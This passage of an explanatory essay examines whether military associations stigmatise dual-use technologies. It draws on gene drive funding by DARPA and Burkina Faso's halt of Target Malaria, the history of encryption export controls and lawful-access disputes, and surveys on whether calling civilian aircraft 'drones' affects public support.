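Defensive work on gene drives still involves making them. One team planned to develop a drive in mice, and another aimed to build reversible drives in *Aedes aegypti*, a mosquito that spreads dengue. DARPA also wanted the United States to stay at the forefront of the field. None of this shows an intention to build a weapon, but a foreign government could reasonably point out that the same work would teach the US military how to make effective drives.

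Todd Kuiken, a policy researcher at North Carolina State University, foresaw the problem in 2017. He welcomed more funding but worried that DARPA's involvement would make people suspicious of gene drives in countries that distrust the US military, including some that might benefit most from malaria control. Esvelt shared the worry but told Scientific American, "No one else is offering us large amounts of money." He also argued that the contracts made research safer by requiring strict containment and public disclosure of planned experiments.

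### The emails of December 2017

That December, activists published more than 1,200 emails and other records, which they called the Gene Drive Files. They had obtained the records lawfully, mostly from North Carolina State University. Campaigners said in a Friends of the Earth press release, *Military Revealed as Top Funder of Gene Drives*, that DARPA had put about $100 million into the field, $35 million more than earlier reports had suggested.

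The release's first paragraph states the $100 million as a fact, but it later says that DARPA "appears to be" the largest funder "if confirmed." The total depends on what one counts. Two of the seven Safe Genes teams were not working on gene drives. One studied mutations from radiation and the other studied treatments for Zika and Ebola. Gizmodo's *Why DARPA Is Investing Big in Gene Drives* counts five teams working on the safety of drives, so even the $65 million overstates what the programme spent on them. But Wegrzyn had said in 2016 that the budget would be similar to those of other DARPA programmes, which ranged from $50 million to $100 million, according to Xconomy's *With New Program, DARPA To Encourage Safety “Brakes” For Gene Editing*. DARPA may also have paid for related work outside the programme.

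Even the claim that the military was the largest funder is uncertain. *Driven to Exterminate*, a later essay by Moloo and Thomas, calls the Gates Foundation "either the first or second largest funder" and says that DARPA's total is disputed. Moloo and Thomas work for ETC Group, a Canadian campaigning organisation that helped to publish the emails. They say the foundation had given $75 million to Target Malaria, a research consortium developing modified mosquitoes for Africa.

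The campaigners had other grounds for suspicion besides the total. DARPA has no conservation mission, yet it was the main backer of the mouse project, which a conservation group led. JASON, a secretive group of scientists that advises the US government, had held a meeting on gene drives that covered their possible hostile use. Campaigners also said that the Gates Foundation had paid a public relations firm, Emerging Ag, $1.6 million for work on gene drives. The firm recruited more than 65 experts, including a DARPA official, and coordinated their contributions to a UN online discussion. Participants could not judge the experts' independence without knowing who had organised them, although the coordination does not show that the experts gave false advice.

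Scientists who took DARPA funding said that their work was defensive. Andrea Crisanti, a co-founder of Target Malaria, said that his DARPA project dealt only with containing a drive's undesirable effects (Eaves, 2017, *DARPA invests $100 million in gene-altering technology*). Eaves also points out that the campaigners' name for gene drives, "genetic extinction technologies," emphasises the worst case.

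The scientist Christophe Boëte was less reassured. In *Gene Drive and Trust in Science*, he argues that lobbying and propaganda threatened public trust, and he quotes a note in the files that DARPA "would like to vet our script to the press." Such vetting is hard to reconcile with the programme's promise of transparency, whatever the research was for.

Jim Thomas, a campaigner at ETC Group, also made a legal argument, telling the *Guardian* that military funding of gene drives might breach the 1977 Environmental Modification Convention. The treaty bans military or other hostile use of techniques that deliberately change natural processes, if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe and harm another member country. Its definition covers changes to living things, so releasing a gene drive to destroy another country's crops could well be a breach. But paying for laboratory research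 into countermeasures is not hostile use, and the treaty explicitly protects peaceful uses. The funding would therefore be a breach only if DARPA was preparing an attack, and the emails do not show that it was.

### Insect Allies

Critics had a stronger case against Insect Allies, another DARPA programme from 2016. It funded research into using aphids, whiteflies and other insects to carry modified viruses into growing crops. The viruses would change the plants' genes within a single season, for example to help them survive a drought or a new disease. The change spreads by infection, whereas a gene drive spreads by inheritance, so the argument that drives are too slow to be useful weapons does not apply.

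Guy Reeves and four co-authors, including Boëte, questioned the programme's purpose in *Agricultural research, or a new bioweapon system?* (*Science*, October 2018). They asked why anyone who wanted to help farmers would use insects, which are hard to control, rather than spray the viruses. A virus that kills a crop is also easier to design than one that protects it. They argued that many people might see the programme as an effort to develop biological agents for hostile purposes and a means of delivering them. If that were its real aim, the programme would breach the Biological Weapons Convention.

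DARPA denied any such aim. It said that many farms lack the equipment for spraying, that all the work was done in closed facilities, and that teams had to build in several independent ways to shut the system down. The lack of spraying equipment is a plausible peaceful reason for using insects, but a working delivery system could still be misused, since it could carry a harmful virus as well as a helpful one.

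Reeves and his co-authors argued that the mere appearance of a weapons programme might lead other countries to start their own, even if DARPA had no bad intentions. This concern is justified for Insect Allies, but extending it to malaria research because DARPA also funds gene drives would need a separate justification.

### What surveys show

Michael Jones and colleagues published the most relevant survey in 2019, *Does the U.S. public support using gene drives in agriculture?* They told 1,018 American adults about possible risks and benefits and asked whether they supported drives against crop pests. Support was 22 percentage points higher, and opposition 19 points lower, when the drive's spread could be limited. Targeting a non-native species rather than a native one raised support by 12 points. Whether the drive replaced or suppressed the pest made a difference of only about two points.

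More than 62% of the survey's respondents trusted American universities and the Department of Agriculture to do the research. Respondents considered private companies and the Department of Defense less trustworthy. People who looked for food labelled as free of genetic modification were more likely to oppose gene drives, but even among them, supporters outnumbered opponents when the spread could be limited.

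These results make it plausible that military funding reduces support, but they don't show by how much. Someone can distrust the Department of Defense and still approve of a drive that it paid for. To measure the effect, researchers would have to describe the same drive to everyone and tell a random half that DARPA had funded it. The effect on support of limiting a drive's spread is better established, and DARPA was paying for research that could make such limits possible. Esvelt's team, for example, was working on a "daisy drive," which loses its parts one at a time until it stops spreading.

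Public approval of genetically modifying animals also depends on the purpose. The 2018 Pew survey in the previous section found that many more Americans approve of modifying mosquitoes to limit disease than of modifying animals for more nutritious meat. In *Public views about editing genes in wildlife for conservation* (2019), Patrice Kohl and colleagues surveyed 1,600 American adults. Respondents considered it more morally acceptable to edit wildlife genes to help a species survive than to reduce or eliminate it. Over 70% agreed that people could easily use the technology for the wrong purposes. The question did not mention the military, so misuse may already worry people who have never heard of DARPA.

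### The moratorium debates

The first calls for a global moratorium on gene drives came before the emails. Campaigners asked for one in 2016 at a meeting of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, but governments rejected it. Science News' *Current CRISPR gene drives are too strong for outdoor use, studies warn* reports that in 2017 Esvelt and other scientists published warnings that a drive could spread far beyond its target area. Campaigners cited Esvelt's warning in their press release. So the ecological case against releases was well established without reference to the Pentagon.

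Governments rejected a moratorium again in November 2018, less than a year after campaigners published the emails. More than a hundred scientists had signed a letter opposing a moratorium. The convention's members instead agreed that countries should consider releasing gene drives only after assessing each case scientifically and putting safeguards in place. According to Courtier-Orgogozo, the members also called for the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous peoples and local communities, but only "where appropriate." In 2024, parties to the convention's biosafety protocol welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing the risks.

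The members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) include governments and conservation groups. In October 2025, they narrowly rejected a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species and adopted a policy that favours judging each use separately. The narrow result shows that opposition remained strong. Gene drives can spread across borders and might eliminate a species, which is enough to explain much of that opposition. There is no good evidence of how many members were also concerned about DARPA.

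### Burkina Faso's halt to Target Malaria

Burkina Faso had over eight million cases of malaria and more than 16,000 deaths from it in 2023, according to AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025). Target Malaria had worked there since 2012 and released sterile, genetically modified male mosquitoes in 2019. In July 2025 the country's biosafety and environmental agencies approved another release. Target Malaria says that an ethics committee and the communities concerned also agreed.

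On 11 August, researchers released about 16,000 male mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan in Burkina Faso. The mosquitoes were genetically modified so that nearly all their offspring would be male, but they carried no gene drive. A week later, police raided the national institute that ran the project. *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025) describes officers searching the scientists and their cars for mosquitoes. On 22 August the government stopped all of the project's activities, and it later sent a team to spray the village with insecticide.

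Patinvoh (2025), in *Burkina*, notes that the ministry gave no reasons in its announcement of the halt, whereas National Daily's *Burkina Faso halts Bill Gates–backed genetically modified Mosquito program* says that the authorities cited ethics, ecology and sovereignty. Hostility to foreign organisations probably contributed, because the military government, which took power in 2022, had revoked the licences of 21 foreign or foreign-funded organisations in June and July.

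Local opponents also had reasons that did not depend on believing the mosquitoes were weapons. Ali Tapsoba, an environmental campaigner, called the project an "open-air laboratory" and wanted the country to use safer alternatives. Moloo (2018) had questioned whether villagers gave informed consent to the earlier release. Burkina Faso's farmers had also abandoned genetically modified cotton after complaints about its quality and cost.

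The military link did appear in propaganda against the project. In 2018 GMWatch described Target Malaria as a consortium funded by Gates and DARPA, and said that DARPA oversaw most of the laboratory work. DARPA funded Crisanti's countermeasures research, but Target Malaria names the Gates Foundation and Open Philanthropy as its core supporters. After the 2025 halt, National Daily reported a pro-Russian activist's claim that Bill Gates and the US Army had financed the project.

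In 2024 fake social media accounts accused Target Malaria of spreading disease and using mosquitoes as biological weapons. Some of the accounts that made the weapons claim also posted pro-Russian material. WHO's *AIRA Infodemic Trends Report* (2024) explained that the project worked on *Anopheles* mosquitoes, so it should not directly affect dengue, which other mosquitoes spread.

T-Invariant blames a Russian disinformation campaign for the halt, but the evidence is circumstantial. The main expert it cites, Joseph Siegle, works at a research centre funded by the US Department of Defense. Siegle said that nobody outside the government knows exactly how it makes decisions, but that it was reasonable to assume Russian involvement. A French government agency had warned against overestimating the influence of African Initiative, the Russian outlet named in many such accusations.

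The timing also suggests DARPA's money was not decisive. Burkina Faso allowed a release in 2019, more than a year after the emails became public. The science minister visited the institute and expressed support in March 2024, and regulators approved the final release in July 2025. The country's politics were what had changed. DARPA's funding may have made the weapons rumours more believable, but similar rumours circulate about projects with no such funding. In 2024, for example, an activist blamed an outbreak in Congo on American laboratories, Western drug companies and the World Health Organization.

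Other African countries did not follow Burkina Faso's example. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* reports that Target Malaria was still working in Uganda with mosquitoes that had no gene drive, although *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa's malaria research* (Nakkazi, 2025) describes how the halt disrupted Ugandan researchers' plans. In June 2026, scientists at a national conference in Tanzania called gene drives a promising tool for eliminating malaria. Their views may not reflect the public's, and their support is far from approval for a release. Still, DARPA's history with gene drives was the same for all three countries, so it cannot by itself explain why only Burkina Faso sent in the police.

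## Encryption, from controlled munition to everyday protection

Encryption had a much closer tie to the military than gene drives, which were linked to it only loosely, through DARPA's funding. For decades, American law classed strong encryption software as a munition, on the same list as tanks and missiles. Few people seem to have found encryption frightening, but the legal label still did damage. Encryption later also became associated with criminals and terrorists.

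Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. A browser uses it to protect a card number on its way to an online shop. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company that carries the message can't read it, and neither can a hacker or police officer who gets into the company's servers.

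### A weapon in law

The US had a sensible reason for classifying encryption as a munition. Allied codebreakers had read German and Japanese messages during the Second World War, and afterwards the US National Security Agency (NSA) wanted foreign governments to keep using codes it could break. Exporters of strong encryption therefore needed a licence from the State Department. This hardly affected the public while the main users were armies, diplomats and banks, but that changed in the 1990s, when ordinary people began to send email and shop online.

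In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer who had campaigned against nuclear weapons, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal authorities spent about three years investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which anyone could legally send abroad. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

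The Clinton administration also tried to shape encryption within the United States. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, an NSA design for encrypting telephone calls. The government would split a copy of each chip's key between two agencies, and police with legal authority to tap a call could obtain both halves. In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80% of Americans opposed the chip after interviewers told them about it, and two-thirds thought the privacy of calls mattered more than preserving wiretaps. This is only one poll, but it suggests that people worried more about the government listening than about encryption.

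The chip also had a technical flaw. Each call carried a block of data that police would need to find the key, and the receiving chip checked that block with a code that had only 65,536 possible values. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in 1994 that a user could find, by trial and error, a fake block that passed the check, and so encrypt calls without letting police recover the key. Few customers bought the chip, and the government gave up on it.

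Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules in court. He wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented, and the State Department told him he would need an arms exporter's licence. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 by two votes to one. The appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so Bernstein's victory never became a binding precedent.

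The government relaxed the controls in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. From January 2000, companies could export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single government review. The lawsuits probably helped, and so did lobbying by software companies, which were losing sales to foreign competitors. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. By then the controls can't have kept strong encryption from many determined adversaries, but they may have delayed its spread in ordinary products, which was useful to the NSA.

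### The cost of export-grade encryption

To sell abroad in the 1990s, American companies made weakened "export-grade" versions of their products. Netscape's browser used 128-bit keys in the United States and keys with only 40 secret bits elsewhere. Each extra secret bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the difference is far larger than it looks. The last column assumes a computer that tries a billion keys a second.

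| Secret bits | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 | 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years |
| 128 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²² years |

In 1995, Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, broke a message encrypted with the 40-bit export version of Netscape's software in eight days, using about 120 workstations and some larger machines. A university department could therefore break the encryption that protected foreign customers' card numbers. Many Americans had the same weak protection because the export version was easier to download.

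The weakness remained after the law that caused it had ended. Website operators kept supporting export-grade encryption so that old browsers could connect, and many left it switched on long after 2000. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, in which an attacker between a user and a website altered the browser's opening request so that it asked for an export-grade key. The server sent one, and a bug in several browsers, including Apple's Safari, made them accept the key even though they had not requested it. The attacker could then work out the private key in several hours with about $100 of rented computing. Over a third of websites with valid security certificates were vulnerable, including the NSA's.

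Two months later another team announced Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of agreeing on keys. It affected about 8% of the million most popular websites. Many of them relied on the same 512-bit prime, so after a week of calculations on it, the team could break individual connections in about a minute.

Researchers demonstrated both attacks, and no large-scale criminal use of either has come to light. Careless programming and neglected servers contributed, as did the export rules. But without those rules, nobody would have built 512-bit keys into these systems as a deliberately weaker option. In the nuclear case, any harm from the military association came mostly through public opinion, whereas with encryption it came through regulation, and the risk fell on people who had never heard of the munitions list.

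### Terrorists' phones and criminals' messages

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans briefly seemed willing to restrict encryption. In a poll taken that week, 72% of respondents thought laws against it would be at least somewhat helpful in preventing similar attacks. Senator Judd Gregg called for the government to have access to encrypted messages, but dropped the idea within weeks, and Congress did not bring back the controls.

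The argument resumed after two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI had an iPhone that one of them had used, but not its passcode. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI guess passcodes without the phone erasing itself. Apple refused, arguing that such software would endanger every iPhone. The dispute was about data stored on a phone rather than messages in transit, but it raised the same problem.

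Polls on the dispute conflicted. Pew found that 51% thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38% thought it should not. Reuters and Ipsos found 46% agreeing with Apple's stance and 35% disagreeing. In March a poll for NBC and the *Wall Street Journal* found 47% against Apple cooperating and 42% in favour. Pew's question mentioned both the FBI's investigation and the security of other users, and respondents may have reacted to whichever seemed more important. These results do not look much like stigma against encryption. Even iPhone owners in Pew's poll leaned slightly towards unlocking, and they presumably had no plans to give up their own encrypted phones.

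The FBI withdrew its case in March 2016 after paying an outside company to open the phone. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that an FBI technical unit did not ask its outside contacts for help until shortly before the bureau went to court, although one was already close to a solution.

EncroChat is a clear example of criminals relying on encryption. The company sold modified phones with encrypted messaging for about £1,500 per six months. In 2020 French and Dutch police got into its system, sent malicious software to the handsets and read messages for more than two months. By June 2023, according to Europol, the operation had led to 6,558 arrests and the seizure or freezing of nearly €900 million. Defendants in several countries argued that the evidence was inadmissible. The English Court of Appeal allowed it in 2021, ruling that police had taken the messages from storage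 on the phones rather than intercepting them in transmission.

Both sides of the encryption debate can cite EncroChat, a small messaging network full of criminals that police hacked. The messages included plans for murders and huge drug shipments, which police would probably have missed otherwise, so the concern about criminal use is justified. Police got the messages without weakening anyone else's messaging app, but hacking is slow and expensive, and it suits a network like EncroChat better than a single suspect among WhatsApp's billions of users.

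### The case for access

Police have long been able to search a home or tap a telephone with a warrant. End-to-end encryption can prevent them from reading messages even when they have a warrant and the crime is serious. The British government made this comparison in a statement quoted in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). A spokesperson said that a judge can authorise access to a suspect's home, parcel or car, and that "the online world is no different." The spokesperson added that elected governments and judges, not technology companies, should decide matters of public safety.

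Child protection makes the argument stronger, because a warrant requires a suspect and many abused children can't report what is happening to them. Often the first sign is an image that a company's software recognises. The software turns each image into a short code and compares it with the codes of known abuse images, which harm the people in them again each time they circulate. In 2023 the American centre that collects these reports received 36 million of them, including about 17.8 million from Facebook and 1.4 million from WhatsApp. WhatsApp can't read its users' messages and depends on other signals, such as profile pictures and complaints. The two services differ in other ways, and many reports are duplicates or lead nowhere, but encryption probably explains some of the gap.

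If criminals knew that a method of access to an encrypted service existed, some would move to another app, but many are careless. Technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in a 2018 essay that criminals would not simply switch services in that case.

The more serious objection is that the same property protects every user. A spare key works just as well for a corrupt employee or a foreign spy as for a detective. A company that builds a way in for British police will also face demands from governments that want to read the messages of journalists or dissidents. Careful design can reduce these risks, for instance by splitting keys or logging every use, but after the Clipper chip few cryptographers believe it can remove them.

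Client-side scanning tries to avoid the problem by checking content on the user's own device before encrypting it. The encryption itself stays intact, but the user no longer has a private conversation in the ordinary sense, and a government could add political images to the list of images the software looks for. Scanning for previously unknown abuse images also produces errors. If software checked a billion private pictures a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would report a million innocent pictures every day. Matching known images produces far fewer errors, which is one reason to treat the two kinds of scanning separately.

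### Britain's order to Apple

In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to keep a way into data stored on iCloud. The order reportedly covered users anywhere in the world, according to *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, a timeline by Privacy International, a campaign group that is suing the government. It affected Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys on users' own devices. Within weeks Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain and told existing users they would have to turn it off. Apple could not legally discuss such an order, but The Record reported that the company said it had "never built a backdoor or master key" and never would.

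In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had replaced the order with one aimed at British users. The change ended Apple's first legal challenge, and Apple filed another in 2026. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance, confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, something ministers had refused to admit for almost two years. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and Martin reports that the main hearing is due in the first half of 2027.

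The order has already led British customers to lose a protection that Apple's customers elsewhere kept, whether or not police ever wanted their data. The government would answer that Apple chose to withdraw the feature and that the order only preserves access police already had. The second point is true of most accounts, since few people had turned the feature on, but those who had were often the people with the most to protect.

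### The European Union's scanning proposal

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that could have required companies to scan even encrypted messages. Opponents call the proposal "Chat Control." By late November 2026 the Commission, the Council of member governments and the European Parliament had provisionally agreed to exclude end-to-end encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest by a privacy community. They still disagreed about voluntary scanning by companies.

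A temporary EU law adopted in July 2026 allows companies to scan messages voluntarily until 3 April 2028. Microsoft can search Outlook and Google can search Gmail, according to Kurier's *EU einig bei „Chatkontrolle“* (2026). WhatsApp and Signal remain exempt, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). The Council and Commission want to make the permission permanent. At least nine governments want it to cover known and new abuse images, as well as grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual abuse. A coalition of children's rights groups also wants grooming included. Parliament wants to limit searches to specific users and, as Rudl reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026), to require a judge's permission.

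On 1 December, a leaked document showed that Ireland, which was chairing the Council, had proposed removing the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the German Bar Association warned this could permit client-side scanning. Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. Breyer (2026), a long-standing opponent of the law, publicised the letter in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. Negotiators planned to finish on 8 December, but Reuter thought it far from certain that they would. If they fail, the temporary law and its exemption for encrypted messages stay in force.

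Hardly anyone in these negotiations treats encryption itself as disreputable. France's representative presented dropping the scanning of encrypted content as a concession to Parliament. The dispute is a poor example of stigma because it is about how to weigh a real harm to children against a real loss of security and privacy for everyone.

### When encrypting email looked paranoid

Encryption carried some stigma among colleagues. For *Secrecy, flagging, and paranoia* (2006), Gaw, Felten and Fernandez-Kelly interviewed people at an activist organisation whose work required secrecy. Even these people, who had more reason than most to encrypt everything, saw universal, routine encryption as paranoid. They also took an encrypted email as a sign that its contents were urgent, and were annoyed when the message turned out to be mundane. Interviews in a single organisation can't show how common these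 attitudes were, but they do show that people there judged encryption partly by what it implied about the sender.

This inference was reasonable as long as few people encrypted anything. In an office of 1,000 people where ten have secrets, if those ten and ten others encrypt their email, half of the encrypted accounts belong to someone with a secret. If all 1,000 people encrypt, the share falls to 1%, and encryption is no longer diagnostic of having a secret, in the sense used in the first section.

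Fourteen years later, Akgul, Abu-Salma and colleagues tested whether the association still held in *Secrecy, Flagging, and Paranoia Revisited*. They showed 357 Americans a description of an invented messaging app called Inara, and randomly varied whether the description called its communication "secure," "encrypted," "end-to-end encrypted" or "military-grade encrypted." They also varied whether the protection was on by default.

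Calling the app "military-grade" rather than "secure" multiplied the odds of a higher paranoia rating for its users by about 2.5, although the typical answer was still neutral. Calling it "encrypted" or "end-to-end encrypted" did not significantly raise the ratings, and neither did having the protection on by default. "Military-grade" also made the app seem more suitable for private matters. Out of ten kinds of privacy-minded user, participants picked an average of 6.1 as likely customers for the "military-grade" app and 3.7 for the "secure" one.

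This is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether a military association makes people think worse of encryption, and the result is mixed. The label made the app's users seem odder but its protection seem more useful. Only about 70 people saw each of those two descriptions. Participants were also less confident that they could explain "military-grade," a vague marketing phrase, so some may have been reacting to the exaggeration rather than to the military association.

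### Encryption by default

By the time of that experiment, most people were using encryption without choosing to. Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance in 2013 had given technology companies a reason to adopt it more widely. Websites once had to pay for the certificates needed for encrypted connections, but in late 2015 a nonprofit called Let's Encrypt began giving them away. A year later, more than half of the pages that Firefox users loaded came over encrypted connections, and by 2020 about 80% did. In 2018, Google's Chrome browser began marking unencrypted pages "Not secure," which made the lack of encryption look suspicious.

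WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for its billion or so users in April 2016, about a week after the FBI dropped its case against Apple. Unlike PGP users, they didn't have to install anything or exchange keys by hand. Gaw and colleagues had predicted that automatic encryption might remove some of the stigma, and Akgul and colleagues read their results as evidence that it had.

Encryption may have spread more because it became convenient than because it lost its stigma. Usman, Hu and colleagues (2023) note in *Distrust of big tech and a desire for privacy* that earlier research mainly blamed the low use of secure email on its complexity and inconvenience. *Contextual Intent* (2026), based on interviews with members of social movements, found that their decisions about privacy involved more than whether to adopt an encrypted tool. Default encryption removed the effort and the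 social signal together, so its success can't show which had been holding people back.

### Salt Typhoon

In late 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese government, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several of the country's telephone companies. The hackers stole customers' call records and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government and politics. They also copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. American law requires telephone companies to make wiretapping possible, and critics of police access had warned for decades that spies would target the systems used for it. Officials did not say that the hackers first got in through those systems, so the intrusion supports the warning but does not prove that the wiretap rules caused the breach.

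Ordinary calls and text messages had no end-to-end encryption, so anyone inside the network could read or hear them. That December an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects American civilian networks, advised the public to use encrypted messaging. Encryption would have protected the content of messages, but not the records of who called whom.

An FBI official on the same press call recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, the bureau's phrase for systems that still let companies answer a warrant. But in written advice published two weeks later, CISA told officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted communications. Its example was Signal, an app whose makers can't read users' messages even if a court orders them to.

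## Civilian drones

The word "drone" has a military association in everyday use, whereas encryption's military label was a legal category that few people outside the industry knew about. In the early 2010s many Americans knew the word from news of US strikes in Afghanistan, Pakistan and Yemen, where large remotely piloted aircraft called Predators fired Hellfire missiles. Companies that hoped to sell small drones to farmers and film crews feared that the name would put the public off. Researchers have tested whether it does by describing the same aircraft to different people under different names.

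### The campaign against the word

The Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), the industry's main trade group, held its convention in Washington in August 2013. The Washington Times (2013) reported that the Wi-Fi password in the press room was "DontSayDrones." The group preferred "unmanned aerial vehicle" (UAV) or "unmanned aerial system" (UAS), which also includes the ground controls and radio link. Its president, Michael Toscano, said that "drone" made people picture Predators firing missiles, while the hall was full of small aircraft for farmers, oil companies and emergency services. He also disliked the suggestion that no human was in control. Doctors had been able to rename MRI largely by themselves, but AUVSI needed the cooperation of journalists, who kept using "drone."

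In *"Drones" vs "UAVs"*, Jay Stanley (2013) explained that the American Civil Liberties Union kept using the word "drone" because readers understood it. He accepted that a $17 million armed Reaper is very different from a toy in somebody's garden, but saw both as the same tool put to different uses. He argued that any new name would acquire the same associations if drone strikes continued, and that the associations of "drone" would improve on their own if the technology proved useful. He also thought that drones deserved some of their bad reputation because they had killed civilians, and that a reminder of the technology's darker uses was "not necessarily a bad thing."

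VICE replied to the drone industry that people could already tell a three-pound hexacopter from a Predator, and quoted Senator Jay Rockefeller, who found the two "fairly simple to separate." It cited a December 2013 poll in which 60% of Americans opposed police drones and 50% opposed delivery drones, and attributed this opposition to worries about privacy and regulation rather than to killings abroad. The percentages can't establish people's reasons, but lower opposition to delivery drones is what one would expect if people were judging each use separately.

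By December 2014 Toscano had stopped resisting the word "drone". Breaking Defense's *Drone Defender Drops D-word Denial* (2014) reports that he used it four times in one conference call. He said that its meaning had changed, and that people who used to think of a Predator now thought of Amazon, which had announced plans to deliver parcels by drone, and of the small aircraft on sale for Christmas. This was a convenient position for him after losing the argument over the word, but researchers were already collecting evidence on whether the name mattered.

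### An experiment with four names

PytlikZillig, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *A Drone by Any Other Name*, surveyed 576 Americans in late 2014 and another 301 in late 2015. Everyone read a short definition of the technology, then a scenario in which an organisation was looking into using it. The researchers varied five features of the scenario at random:

- The name was "drone," "aerial robot," "UAV" or "UAS."
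- The purpose was economic (such as delivering packages), environmental (sampling water) or security (looking for illegal activity).
- The user was the US government or a private company.
- Computers controlled the aircraft fully, partly or not at all.
- The text framed the purpose as gaining a benefit or as preventing a harm.

This makes 144 possible scenarios, with only about six people each. To compare names, the researchers pooled everyone who read the same one, around 220 people per name. Participants rated their approval and support on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

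| Change in the scenario | Difference in support | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Security instead of environmental purpose | −1.36 | 10.5% |
| Economic instead of environmental purpose | −0.58 | 2.1% |
| Company instead of government | −0.26 | 0.6% |
| Gaining a benefit instead of preventing a harm | −0.23 | 0.5% |
| No computer control instead of partial | −0.22 | 0.3% |
| Full computer control instead of partial | −0.04 | under 0.1% |
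| "UAS" instead of "drone" | −0.18 | 0.2% |
| "UAV" instead of "drone" | +0.04 | under 0.1% |
| "Aerial robot" instead of "drone" | +0.09 | under 0.1% |

Variance measures how widely people's ratings spread around the average, and is calculated as the average squared distance from it. A factor's share is the portion of the variance associated with that factor. Suppose ratings have a variance of 2.5, and two equally large groups that read different texts give average ratings of 4.5 and 5.5. Each group's average is half a point from the overall average of 5, so the difference between the groups contributes 0.5², or 0.25, which is 10% of the variance. The other 90% is disagreement among people who read the same text.

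Purpose accounted for about 13% of the variance in support for drones. In 2014, 39% of people who read about drones being used for security supported that use, compared with 68% of those who read about an environmental use. The user and the framing had small but statistically significant effects. The differences by name and level of autonomy were small enough to be due to chance.

Purpose mattered much more than the name partly because the purposes were so different. Catching criminals and testing river water raise different questions, whereas the four names all referred to the same aircraft, which the survey had just defined. The security scenarios involved watching for crime on American soil, not military strikes, so the low support for them is not evidence that fear of military drones spread to civilian ones.

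The study makes it very unlikely that the name matters nearly as much as the purpose, but the name may still have some effect. The 95% confidence interval for replacing "drone" with "UAV" runs from about −0.25 to +0.33 points, so the study could easily have failed to detect a spillover of 0.2 points, the size used in the invented example in the first section.

The participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and earned 25 or 50 cents each. They were a convenience sample rather than a cross-section of the country, 36 years old on average and liberal-leaning. Random assignment makes the comparison between names fair for these people, but others might react differently.

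Participants who trusted the drone's user more were much more supportive of its use. Adding ratings of the user's honesty and competence, along with participants' political attitudes, raised the share of variance in support explained from 13% to 40%. However, the researchers did not randomly assign trust, so some participants may have trusted an organisation more because they liked what it planned to do.

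Australian research also suggests that the name used for drones matters little. Clothier, Greer and colleagues (2015), in *Risk perception and the public acceptance of drones*, found in two surveys that terminology had a minimal effect on perceived risk and acceptability, even though military use was among people's main concerns. They thought most people had yet to form an opinion. Wild, Murray and colleagues, in *Public Perception of Drones… or Should that be Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems?*, also found little difference between terms. People slightly preferred "remotely piloted aircraft systems" to "drones", but this was significant only at the 90% level, a looser standard than the usual 95%.

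### Larger and more representative samples

The Nebraska group repeated its experiment several times. *Public Opinions of Unmanned Aerial Technologies in 2014 to 2019* (PytlikZillig, Walther and colleagues, 2019) covers the original participants and four new samples, 7,262 people in all. One new sample was 1,946 more Mechanical Turk workers in 2016. The other three were recruited to match the American population, with 2,089 people in 2016, 1,050 in 2018 and 1,300 in 2019.

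With this many people, the name did have a statistically significant effect. "Drone" attracted the most support, the opposite of what the industry had feared. "UAV" scored 0.17 points lower and "UAS" 0.16 points lower. "Aerial robot" scored 0.10 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance. The name accounted for only 0.2% of the variance, compared with nearly 7% for purpose, and its effect appeared mainly in 2018 and 2019. It had no detectable effect on trust in the aircraft, their users or their regulators.

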